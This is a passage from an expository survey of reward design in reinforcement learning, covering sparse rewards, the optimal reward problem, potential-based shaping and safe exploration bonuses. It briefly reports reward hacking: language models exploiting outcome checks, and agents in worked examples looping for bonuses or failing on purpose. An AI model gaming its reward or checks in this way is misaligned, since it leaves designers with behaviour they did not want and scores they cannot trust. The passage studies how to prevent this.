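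McAleer and colleagues kept this reward and changed where training began. They started from the solved cube and scrambled it with random moves, so some training positions were only a move or two from the goal. They trained a neural network to estimate the value of these nearby positions, then used its estimates to train it on positions further away. Combined with a search through possible moves, the network solved all 640 scrambled test cubes, with a median solution of 30 moves. A single rewarded state was enough, but only because the researchers knew the goal state and had a perfect model of the cube. They name *Montezuma's Revenge* and the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban* as other environments with many states and few rewards.

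Another option is to turn the task into a game. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (2020) observes that this is challenging for control problems with no natural opponent. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), one copy of the agent, Alice, sets tasks for another, Bob. This gives Bob a curriculum, but it requires adding an internal reward for playing the game to the sparse reward of the real task.

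### Fewer targets

There is also a safety argument for rewarding only the outcome. Every term in a reward is something the agent can maximise at the expense of the rest. *Goals and Rewards*, a reader's notes on Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives the example of chess, where the reward should be +1 for winning, 0 for a draw and −1 for losing. A program that also earned points for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game. (DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, chose rule-based rewards for its R1 language model partly to avoid reward hacking.)

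A designer can limit the danger by keeping the additions small. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), agents search for documents to answer questions. The main reward is F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answer matches the correct one, and the agent can earn up to 0.25 more for finding useful documents. A completely correct answer always earns more than a completely wrong one, but an answer scoring 0.5 with the full bonus gets 0.75, which beats an answer scoring 0.7 with no bonus. The researchers checked saved attempts for such reversals before choosing the size of the bonus. With five bonuses of this size, even a completely wrong answer could earn 1.25 and beat a correct one with no bonus.

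When every attempt at a question gets the same F1 score, the agent can still learn from this bonus but not from an outcome reward alone.

A reward with only one term can still be exploited. The robot arm that flipped the Lego block exploited a single measurement, and R2D3 found a bug in Hard-Eight when its only reward was for the apple. Current language models also exploit outcome checks. A win at Go is unusually safe to reward because the rules that decide the winner also define what the designer wants. In most tasks, rewarding only the outcome removes the loopholes that extra terms would create but leaves any in the outcome check.

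### Whether one number is enough

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object to combining all of an agent's aims into one number. They agree that maximising a single reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and even a basic form of language. But they think an agent should receive a separate reward for each aim, because most real tasks have several that conflict.

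Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose a self-driving taxi has three possible policies. One scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, another scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and the third scores 4 for both. The designer might well prefer the balanced policy. But no weighted sum of safety and speed will favour it, because if the weights add up to 1, it always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

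This objection applies to weighted sums, but a single reward need not be a weighted sum. A reward based on the lower of the two scores would rank the balanced policy highest, although the agent might have to keep track of its running totals. Strict priorities are harder to deal with. If safety always comes first, any chance of a crash makes a fast journey worse than a slow, safe one. No probability of a crash makes the two equally good, so the goal violates continuity and no single reward can express it.

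Bowling and colleagues accept that multiple rewards can express more goals, but reply that the extra goals break at least one of their conditions. That settles the matter only if no reasonable goal can break them. Drivers accept small risks to save time, which suggests that few of them give safety strict priority. Limits on expected harm are more common, and they can violate independence because mixing two options with the same very safe one may bring both under the limit and reverse their order. Someone who thinks such limits are reasonable can take the theorem as support for Vamplew and colleagues.

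They also point out that animals have separate drives for food, water and company, and that the value of each changes with circumstances. This is weaker evidence against a single reward, because that reward can depend on the animal's state, with food counting for more when the animal is hungry. Their point about changing goals is stronger. An agent that has learned about safety and speed separately can adapt almost at once when the designer changes their importance, whereas one that has seen only the total reward may have to learn again.

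Their safety argument is compatible with the case for fewer targets, though the two seem to conflict. They compare the pebble collector to Nick Bostrom's imagined machine that turns all the world's resources into paperclips, and argue that separate rewards for safety and other concerns would make such behaviour less likely and easier to diagnose. The case for fewer targets applies to rewards for things that the designer wants only as a means to something else. Safety and these other concerns are things the designer actually wants, so leaving them out misspecifies the reward, just as rewarding the capture of chess pieces does.

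Vamplew and colleagues think internal rewards can be useful even to an agent with a single external reward. Taste rewards an animal for eating long before the nutrients benefit it, and an artificial agent could similarly reward itself for events that tend to precede its external reward. Silver and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, saying that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal if the reward is chosen to serve that goal.

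## The view that a limited learner needs its own reward

That footnote touches on an older line of research that Satinder Singh, a co-author of "Reward is enough", helped to start. A designer has a true objective and must choose a reward for the agent to maximise. On this view the two should often differ, although most designers try to make them match. Every real agent is a limited learner, with too little memory, computation or experience to find the optimal policy, so it may do better on the designer's objective if it pursues a somewhat different reward.

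### The optimal reward problem

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto took the idea from evolution. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but it has also made food, play and exploration rewarding in themselves, probably because these helped earlier generations reproduce. A designer could choose a reward in a similar way, by letting agents learn from many candidate rewards and keeping the one whose agents do best.

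The designer scores an agent with a fitness function F. It applies to the agent's whole history h, which is everything the agent observed and did in its lifetime, including its early mistakes. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward as

r* = argmax_{r ∈ R} 𝔼_{M ∼ P} 𝔼_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)]

Here R is the set of candidate rewards, and A(r) is the agent, with its learning algorithm and all its settings, learning from reward r. M is an environment drawn from a distribution P, and ⟨A(r), M⟩ is the distribution of histories that this agent produces in M. To score a candidate, the designer draws an environment, runs a new agent in it for its full lifetime, and calculates F, which the agent never receives. The designer repeats this many times and averages the results.

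If R includes a reward that gives the agent F as it earns it, the optimal reward does at least as well on average, by definition. It does strictly better only if the agent is limited. Some agents run out of time before they have learned much from a rare reward. Others have too little memory, or plan too few steps ahead, to find the best policy however long they train. Singh and colleagues quote a parallel argument about people, by Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. On that argument, someone who fully understood how the world works would have the most descendants by aiming only to have descendants, but without such understanding it helps to value eating and sex for their own sake.

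### Eating and drinking

The best-known test is the Hungry-Thirsty task, on which Booth and colleagues based the food-and-water grid world in their study of experts. In both versions, the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. In the original, walls with gaps divide a 6 × 6 grid into four rooms, and the food and water stay in the same two corners throughout the agent's life of 75,000 steps. Eating relieves hunger for one step. Fitness increases by one for each step the agent is not hungry, and drinking adds nothing.

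Suppose the walk from the water to the food takes ten steps. The agent can still eat on arrival only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). When it can, it gets ten meals on average before thirst returns. Fitness is therefore late and unreliable evidence that drinking is useful.

Singh and colleagues used Q-learning agents that could see their own position, hunger and thirst. Each candidate reward again consisted of four numbers, here between −1 and 1, and the researchers tried 3,240 of them. The best was:

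| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

They compared it with rewards based only on fitness. The simplest of these, a positive number when the agent is not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Rewards with one number for hungry and another for not hungry did better, but many of the four-number rewards beat even the best of these throughout the agent's life. The paper shows the margin only as a curve and reports that the differences were highly significant (p < 10⁻⁵).

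The negative numbers probably help as Koenig and Simmons's action penalties do, by making untried actions look better than tried ones. But the best two-number reward could do this too, so the rest of the margin must come from something else. It seems to come from the gap of 0.04 between the rewards for being hungry and thirsty and for being hungry but not thirsty, which amounts to a small reward for drinking. Every reward that beat the best two-number one penalised thirst, and performance peaked when the penalty was 0.04. With much larger penalties, the agent kept its thirst quenched but ate less.

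This reward makes drinking immediately beneficial, so the agent presumably doesn't have to wait for the value of eating to pass back, step by step, from the food to the water. Drinking forever was the best policy under some of the rewards that experts wrote for Booth and colleagues, but it isn't under this one, because standing at the water still earns at most −0.01 per step.

A second experiment put the food in boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps, so nothing it did then could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 rewards gave a hungry agent a slightly smaller penalty for a half-open box than for a closed one (−0.01 against −0.05). With this reward, the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes and ate at a nearly constant rate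 as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for fitness could not start learning that boxes led to food until the food appeared. The search had already built the importance of boxes into the best reward by scoring each candidate on whole lifetimes.

### Relaxing the learner's limits

If these rewards work by compensating for an agent's limits, their advantage should disappear when the limits do. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with an agent that hunts worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent can see the worm and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. Planning eight steps ahead is always enough to reach the worm.

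The designer's objective was the number of worms eaten. Each alternative reward combined a term for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that place. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best combination at each planning depth. At depth 0, where the agent acts at random regardless of the reward, the bonus made no difference. At depth 8 or more, the agent acted optimally with the task reward alone. At the depths in between, the bonus helped a lot. In some cases, an agent with the best reward did as well as one that planned two steps further ahead with the task reward.

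More planning did not help when the agent was limited in what it could see and remember. In Singh and colleagues' version of the task, the agent could plan ahead without limit but could see a worm only when in the same square. It also assumed that its current observation contained all the relevant information, so it kept expecting food where it had found some before. With the task reward alone, it ate about one worm in 10,000 steps and usually got stuck. An agent moving at random ate about 60, and one with the best reward ate about 409. That reward had a weight of 0.989 on the bonus and only 0.147 on eating. The bonus kept the agent searching the corridors systematically for its whole life, which a temporary push to explore would not have done.

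The reward did not remove the limit, though. In longer runs of the same task by Sorg and colleagues, the agent with the best reward ate about 65% as many worms as one that remembered which corridors it had already checked and planned accordingly. The second agent needed only the task reward. When a designer can build such a memory, it is the better solution, and the view that the task reward is enough is the stronger one.

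Another experiment shows how closely the best reward depends on the agent's limit. A dark room lay on the shortest route to the worm, and the agent could not tell the room's two squares apart. With the task reward, it kept entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalised the agent for going where its predictions were poor, so it took the longer route and ate 90 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 14 under the task reward. A standard curiosity bonus does the opposite, rewarding the agent for prediction error, so adding one would probably have made matters worse.

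### Paying for the search

None of these results count the steps needed to find the reward. In Hungry-Thirsty, trying 3,240 rewards for one lifetime each takes 243 million steps, even with a single environment and a single learning rate. An agent that used those steps to learn from the task reward might well catch up.

*Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) tests whether an agent still benefits from searching for a better reward than the task reward when the search uses some of the agent's own limited computation. The paper calls this benefit strong mitigation, whereas weak mitigation requires only that a better reward exists. The agent has two parts. One plans actions to maximise the current reward, and the other keeps adjusting that reward, judging each adjustment by the task reward that follows.

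In a small foraging task, the two-part agent did better than an ordinary agent only when it had less than about 0.22 milliseconds for each decision. With more time, the ordinary agent did better by planning further ahead, and at a depth of 11 steps it was optimal.

The researchers also tried the board game Othello, against a fixed opponent. The adjustable reward gave a weight to each of the 64 squares and added up the weights of the squares each side held. The program adjusted these weights according to whether it won, so weights that led to defeat, as they could by encouraging it to collect pieces at the expense of winning, would tend not to last. Adjusting the reward nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest search setting, but with equal computing time the two-part agent still won more often.

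The method was less reliable when both parts were learning. In a taxi-driving task, one version learned to choose a different reward for each situation, in effect setting subgoals. It did well when the planner had a correct model of the environment, but poorly when the planner had to learn the model as it went. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the planner's changing behaviour misled the part that chose rewards.

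### Finding rewards automatically

Exhaustive search, which tries every combination of values, is only possible when a reward consists of a few numbers. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, instead used genetic programming, which repeatedly selects the most successful programs in a population and varies them. On Hungry-Thirsty, the evolved programs beat the best reward found by exhaustive search. Adding up to four random variables to their inputs slowed the genetic search only a little. These were early results from one small grid.

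A search by gradient needs fewer candidates, since it calculates which small change to the reward would improve the outcome. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, developed such a method, called BARFI. It starts from a task reward and an auxiliary reward that the designer has suggested, and learns how to combine them:

r_φ(s, a) = φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · r_task(s, a) + φ₃(s) · r_aux(s, a)

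An inner loop trains a policy on r_φ, and an outer loop changes φ to raise the policy's return on the task reward alone. It is hard to work out how a change in φ affects the final policy, because that policy results from thousands of updates. BARFI uses the fact that the updates average to zero once training has settled. If φ changes slightly, the policy must shift by just enough to bring them back to zero, and BARFI can calculate this shift without retracing the training. The outer loop also favours rewards that work with a small discount factor, which steers it towards rewards that give the agent useful feedback straight away.

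Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI on balancing a pole on a cart, with a top score of 500. When the auxiliary reward encouraged good actions, BARFI scored 487, and adding the auxiliary reward to the task reward scored 499. When the auxiliary reward encouraged the actions of a bad policy, BARFI scored 476 and adding the rewards scored 9. In a grid world with a bonus of 50 for entering the central square and 100 for reaching the goal, BARFI learned to penalise the central square, which removed the incentive to circle there.

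Related methods come from meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. Researchers have used it to learn rewards for planning, the scores in potential-based shaping, and even complete update rules. Gupta and colleagues note that most of these methods work back through a record of the inner updates. This takes a lot of memory, so they often cover only one or a few updates.

All these searches depend on the fitness or task reward to tell good candidates from bad ones. If no candidate ever leads an agent to the goal, they all score zero, and the search can stall for the same reason the agent does. In the key-and-door example, the benefit of rewarding each correct choice would show up in the scores only if the search happened to try a reward that got some agent through the door.

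Language models offer a way round this, because they can propose sensible rewards before any agent has succeeded. Eureka, a system from 2024, gives a language model a description of the task and some of the environment's code. The model writes reward programs and revises them based on how well agents trained with them perform.

*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) removes the task description and the success scores as well. A model that handles both text and images writes ten reward programs, each from a different persona, and the system trains agents on each program. At intervals, the model compares recordings of the agents in pairs and picks the more successful agent in each pair. It then keeps, drops or rewrites each reward, or stops if the task looks solved.

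The four test environments combine many of the difficulties described earlier. In the first, the agent must find the key to one of six rooms. In the second, it must collect three tools in the dark and use each on the right obstacle. The third, "Medusa's Revenge", has a locked chamber, a guardian with a lethal ray, and a decoy chest near the start that ends the episode. In the fourth, a robot arm must press one button to uncover another. The task reward comes only at the end, and in the partially observable versions the agent discovers some objects only by reaching or uncovering them.

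In these versions, WATERFALL's agents earned higher returns than agents trained on the task reward, on exploration bonuses or on rewards from other language-model systems, including Eureka, which had the task description and the true success scores. The paper plots these returns, but gives exact figures for a check on the system's decisions to accept a reward and stop. Triantafyllidis and colleagues counted a reward as successful if at least 80% of its training runs completed the task at least half the time towards the end of training. Ten of the eleven accepted rewards met this standard, and 94 of the 105 individual runs reached the 50% completion rate. In the partially observable version of Medusa's Revenge, 17 of the 20 runs with accepted rewards reached completion rates above 91%, and the other three reached between 6% and 42%.

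In Medusa's Revenge, agents trained on the model's first drafts of the rewards never completed the task. Success depended on revising the rewards after observing how agents behaved with each one, as the optimal reward problem would suggest. But the learning curves count each agent's steps separately, and WATERFALL trains agents on up to ten rewards, so the comparison with a single exploration bonus is biased in WATERFALL's favor.

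The system also replaces the fitness function with a model's assessment of success. In a direct test, the model picked the better agent in 169 of 180 comparisons. This is good evidence that it can judge success in games with keys, doors and treasure, where the goal is easy to guess. Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several objectives, and in a less familiar task the model might choose the wrong one.

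### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues raise the main objection to tuning rewards by trial and error. When they changed the learner, as described earlier, the new ranking of candidate rewards for Hungry-Thirsty was nearly unrelated to the old one. A designer who picks the top-ranked reward under one set-up has therefore overfitted it to that set-up. The practitioners in their user study ran the same risk, since each tested rewards on an algorithm of their own choice, and Booth and colleagues found signs of overfitting there too.

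Defenders of the optimal reward problem can accept all of this. Their formula includes the agent A, so they would expect the best reward to change with the agent. Gupta and colleagues count this as a strength. They prove that a learned reward can cancel a known bias in a popular kind of learning algorithm. But with an algorithm that lacks the bias, the same correction would presumably introduce one.

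The objection matters most when a designer keeps the reward and changes the agent, as research teams often do. The new agent may learn badly, or it may learn too well and find a reward-maximising policy that the old agent could not.

One of Sorg and colleagues' own rewards shows how this could happen. The task was to swing a two-jointed arm until its tip rose above a line at height 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, which ended the episode. The best reward at each step was roughly the tip's height minus 0.1, and it helped a basic Q-learning agent finish sooner. But an agent that kept the tip's average height above 0.1 without crossing the line would earn more the longer it delayed finishing. The arm's motor may be too weak for that, but if it is strong enough, the reward is misspecified and worked only because the agent was not good enough to exploit it.

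To answer the objection, defenders would need to test the winning rewards against the task reward on learners that played no part in the search. The best few rewards could carry over to new learners even if the correlation across all the candidates is low, and there is a little evidence that some do. In the arm task, roughly the same reward was best at every level of detail in the agent's representation of its surroundings. Sorg and colleagues also swapped the best rewards between the dark room and a second environment, where a fan blew the agent off course. Both rewards still worked well, but the learner was the same in both environments.

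A search could also guard against overfitting by averaging each reward's results over several learners, just as it already averages over environments. None of the searches above did this. Singh and colleagues scored each reward at the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best, so a reward that worked at only one setting was not penalized. WATERFALL used the same learning algorithm and settings for every candidate within an environment.

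If rewards don't carry over from one learner to another, the designer has to search again for each new learner. Bratman and colleagues point out that even a search that takes a lot of effort can be worthwhile if the designer uses the reward for long enough. An overfitted reward stops being useful as soon as the learner changes, which may be long before its benefits have made up for the effort of finding it.

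## The view that added rewards must not change the best behaviour

A reward tuned to one learner can fail with a better learner. A designer can guard against this by adding only rewards that leave the best behaviour the same as under the task reward alone, so that a better learner has no new loophole to exploit. An agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles did much to motivate the theory of such rewards.

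### Riding in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing part. The agent observed the tilt of the bicycle, how the tilt was changing, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over, and it learned to balance after about 500 falls on average. It could learn from this penalty because it received it constantly, since a beginner falls almost at once (the longest ride in one agent's first 151 attempts was seven metres).

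A beginner almost never reaches a distant goal, though, so the researchers added a reward for riding towards it but no penalty for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the other half.

In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) uses a row of four positions leading to a goal to show how added rewards can change the best behaviour. Each move along the row earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move forward, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can earn more by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move back, the two steps together earn −2, as they did before the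 designer added anything.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

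The theorem is that every optimal policy under the combined reward is also optimal under the task reward, and the other way round.

To prove it, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In this telescoping sum, the potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer gives the end of an episode a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. In a task that never ends, the last state's term approaches zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

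The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀) because s₀ comes before its first action. The return of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, and the whole ranking of policies is unchanged, which is a stronger result than the theorem. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, which is useful because agents rarely find the exact optimum.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward without this form changes the best policy for some combination of environment and task reward. A designer who knows the environment can still safely add some rewards that lack this form. In the plain key-and-door example, the agent can get the key only once per episode and cannot open the door without it, so a flat bonus of 0.1 for the key is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by characterising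 all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

### The key, picked up again and again

The flat bonus stops being harmless if the agent can put the key down. Suppose that putting it down and picking it up each take one step, that the agent can do both as often as it likes, and that γ = 0.99. An agent that does nothing else collects the bonus every second step. Counting from the first pick-up, this is worth

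0.1 × (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9801) ≈ 5.03

Opening the door gives a reward of only 1. The door is ten steps past the key, so picking up the key once and going straight to the door gives a discounted return of about 1.00 (0.1 + 0.99¹⁰). The best policy is to stay with the key for ever.

A smaller bonus would avoid this, but the designer would have to know how small, and the limit depends on the discount factor. In this example the limit is about 0.018, but it would fall to about 0.002 if γ were raised to 0.999, because the agent would give more weight to distant rewards.

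If the bonus is replaced with a potential of 0.5 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Putting it down one step later gives −0.5, which is −0.495 after discounting, so the loop adds nothing to the total however many times the agent repeats it. On the way to the door, the agent loses 0.005 for each step it holds the key and 0.5 when the episode ends. After discounting, these penalties cancel the reward for the pick-up. The agent's total is the same as with the task reward alone, but it receives the first sign of progress ten choices earlier.

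Without the discount factor in the formula, picking up the key would add 0.5 to the reward and putting it down a step later would subtract 0.495 after discounting, so each loop would produce a small net gain. With a potential of 5, the gains from repeated loops would total about 2.51, compared with 1.38 for going to the door.

Episode endings cause errors too. Suppose the potential is 1 while the agent holds the key, and the designer sets it to 0 when the door opens but forgets to do so when the agent fails. In the plain version, an agent that gets the key and then immediately makes a wrong choice ends the episode with a potential of 1. From the start of the episode, this is worth 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90, while opening the door is worth 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, so the best policy is now to get the key and fail on purpose. Setting the potential to zero at every ending removes the problem.

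### What a potential does for a learner

The theorem covers the ranking of policies, but not how quickly an agent learns or which policy it has when training stops. Most practical objections to potential-based shaping come from these two limits.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what shaping does to a Q-learning agent. Take one agent that receives shaping rewards and another that does not, but whose starting estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. After the same step, the first agent corrects its estimate in proportion to

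r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where Q is its table of estimates. The second agent's estimates are Q + Φ, and putting these into the ordinary update gives the same expression. Both agents therefore make the same corrections throughout training. The extra Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best, and the usual ways of choosing actions lead to identical behaviour.

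For such an agent, shaping is only a first guess at the values of states, but a good guess can greatly reduce the experience the agent needs. The ideal potential is the value of each state under an optimal policy, because every correct action then has a total reward of zero and every mistake immediately gets a negative total reward. In the key-and-door example, the agent would learn from each choice separately. But a designer who knew these values would already know how to solve the task, so in practice the potential is an estimate.

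Ng and colleagues showed how to build potentials from rough estimates of distance and from subgoals. In one of their tests, as Klassen describes it, an agent crossed a grid in which each move went the intended way only about 80% of the time. The potential was minus the estimated number of steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another test, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rose with each flag. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) suggest a similar potential for balancing a pole on a cart, based on the pole's angle. If the agent is penalised only for letting the pole fall, it has to wait for that penalty to affect its estimates for earlier states. Adding the potential lets it learn sooner that tipping is bad.

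A potential can also help without containing any information about the route. Suppose a Q-learning agent in the plain key-and-door example starts with every estimate at zero and always takes the option with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. With the task reward alone, it needs about a million episodes to open the door. Adding a potential of 0.5 for every state and zero for every ending creates a penalty of 0.005 for a correct choice before the door and 0.5 for a wrong one. The agent then never repeats a wrong choice, so it opens the door by its twenty-first episode.

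This is a safer form of Koenig and Simmons's action penalty. A plain penalty made failing immediately the best policy, but the flat potential lowers every policy's return by exactly 0.5, so opening the door remains the best policy.

With a potential of −0.5, opening the door is still best, but the agent learns poorly. A wrong choice now earns 0.5 because it takes the agent from a state with a negative potential to an ending with a potential of zero. If the agent's first choice is wrong, it learns of this reward and repeats the mistake in every later episode, so it never opens the door. Some random exploration would help, but it would have to work against the estimates at every choice. Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can make the search take exponentially long, as can starting estimates that are too low.

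Agents with neural networks don't have a separate entry for each state, so the equivalence is less useful for them. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may still help these agents, since a potential can depend on features that the agent's own representation leaves out. However, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a simulated humanoid, found that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping rewards. Potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the size of the added rewards, so it needed less tuning. This is expected, since making a potential ten times larger cannot change the best policy.

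*Unpacking Reward Shaping*, a 2022 paper by Abhishek Gupta, Aldo Pacchiano and colleagues, examines learning speed. It analyses an algorithm that uses a designer's rough estimates of state values to scale its exploration bonuses and cap its own estimates. If the rough estimates are good enough, the agent can ignore parts of the environment that could not lie on a good route. This lowers the theoretical bound on how much experience it needs, by an amount that depends on how much it can ignore. In the key-and-door example, every state before the door lies on the only successful route, so the agent could ignore little.

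### Limited planners and faulty task rewards

A potential can change the behaviour of an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead, even though the optimal policy is the same. When the agent adds up its rewards over the next d steps, the telescoping sum includes γᵈΦ(s_d), the potential of the last state it can foresee. This term acts as an estimate of the rewards after that state, so it can make the agent's behaviour better or worse.

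People who think a limited learner needs its own reward would drop the condition altogether. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* cites shaping as one example of a helpful reward that differs from the designer's own. The worm-hunting agent's permanent bonus for searching changed which policy was best under the combined reward, so a rule allowing only potential-based rewards would have ruled out that bonus.

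The condition does not help if the task reward is wrong. Shaping preserves the entire ranking of policies, including any mistakes in it. In the Lego experiment, the reward would still favour turning the block over, whatever potential the designer added. A potential that helped the agent handle the block might even make it learn to turn the block over sooner.

### Potentials that change during training

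A designer may want to revise a potential as the agent learns. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (2002) argued that some prior knowledge does not fit into a fixed set of added rewards. In a simulator where an agent learned to walk on two legs, the paper compared added rewards that emerged from the agent's early experience with fixed added rewards and with no added rewards.

The proof still works for a changing potential if each potential enters the sum twice with the same value, once when the agent arrives in a state and once when it leaves. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give a version in which the potential at time t is Φ_t and the added reward is γΦ_t₊₁(s′) − Φ_t(s). Suppose that the agent picks up the key while holding it has a potential of 0.5, and that the designer then lowers this to 0.3. Putting the key down must still reduce the reward by 0.5. If it reduced the reward by only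 0.3, the agent would keep the difference and could repeat this whenever the potential rose and fell again.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods that change rewards during training. The classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, but in modern systems the estimates, feedback and measures of novelty all shift as the agent learns. The paper also examines whether guarantees still hold under common engineering practices, such as reusing stored experience and rescaling rewards. It concludes that the relation between the speed of these shifts and the learner's stability is still unresolved.

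Reusing stored experience can break the cancellation, because it may contain added rewards that the system calculated from an old potential, and these do not cancel with rewards from a new one. Clipping can break it too. Some game-playing agents clip every reward to between −1 and 1. If the potential rises by 0.5 on each of six moves in a loop and drops by 3 on the seventh, the added rewards should sum to roughly zero. After clipping, the drop subtracts only 1, so the agent gains about 2 from each loop, much as the circling bicycle did.

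### Making exploration bonuses safe

Exploration bonuses do not usually take the form of a potential. A novelty bonus depends on what the agent has seen before, not just on its current state, and the agent does not lose the bonus when it leaves that state. However, the terms of the telescoping sum still cancel if the potential depends on the agent's whole history, as long as each value is added once and subtracted once.

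Grant Forbes and colleagues applied this fact in a 2024 method called potential-based intrinsic motivation. In its simplest form, the method gives the agent exploration bonuses during an episode and subtracts their total at the end, adjusted for discounting. At γ = 0.99, for example, a bonus of 0.1 received ten steps before the end leads to a deduction of 0.111. Every finished episode then has the same return as it would with the task reward alone.

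An agent that foresaw the later deduction of the bonuses would have no reason to pursue them. The bonuses can still guide a learner, presumably because it learns from immediate rewards long before it learns about a distant deduction. The method's benefit therefore depends on the learner being limited, although its guarantee holds for any learner. The guarantee also requires every episode to end, so that the bonuses are deducted. In the version of the key-and-door example without a time limit, an agent that received a bonus for each pick-up could keep collecting bonuses for ever without any being deducted.

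BAMDP shaping, by Aly Lidayan, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell (a co-author of the original theorem), treats the agent's knowledge as part of the state. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of an agent that is still learning about its environment. The designer assigns potentials to what the agent knows, so an added reward corresponds to a gain in knowledge. In the key-and-door example, the potential could rise by 0.01 for each new position the agent discovers. There are only 21 positions, so the potential could never rise by more than 0.21 in total.

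The main guarantee applies to a designer who is training a whole learning procedure over many tasks, because one policy can cover both the exploring and what follows only in that setting. A similar result holds for ordinary reinforcement learning if the potential is bounded and never falls. Such a potential must eventually level off, and the agent then earns no more added reward by exploring. The guarantee covers the agent's long-run behaviour, so a potential that rises when the agent gains useless knowledge could still waste much of its training.

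### Exploring only while it costs nothing

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) leaves the exploration bonus unchanged and restricts the policy instead. The agent maximises the task reward plus the bonus, but only among policies that earn the maximum possible task reward. If the agent could meet this condition exactly, the bonus would affect only the choice among policies that are equally good at the task.

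Nobody knows in advance how much task reward the best policy earns, so their method, EIPO, uses an approximation. It trains two policies. The first maximises the task reward alone, and the second maximises

(1 + α) · r_task + β · r_aux

The extra weight α starts at the same value in every game. If the second policy earns less task reward than the first, the method raises α, which makes the bonus matter less, and if it earns more, the method lowers α. The two policies take turns at acting and learning, and each also learns from the other's experience. This relies on the assumption that they behave fairly similarly.

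The researchers illustrate the problem with a small map. The agent earns 1 for each step it spends at one spot near the top. Dots in a corridor at the bottom appear in new places every episode, so they always look novel. An agent with an ordinary exploration bonus spent its time in the corridor and did worse than one with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. It put more weight on the bonus until it found the spot, then shifted back to the task reward.

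They then tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. The bonus came from random network distillation (RND), which rewards an agent for reaching screens where it poorly predicts the output of a fixed, random neural network. They estimated how likely each method was to beat an agent trained on the task reward alone. With the ordinary bonus the probability was 0.49, because gains in some games cancelled losses in others. With EIPO it was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67).

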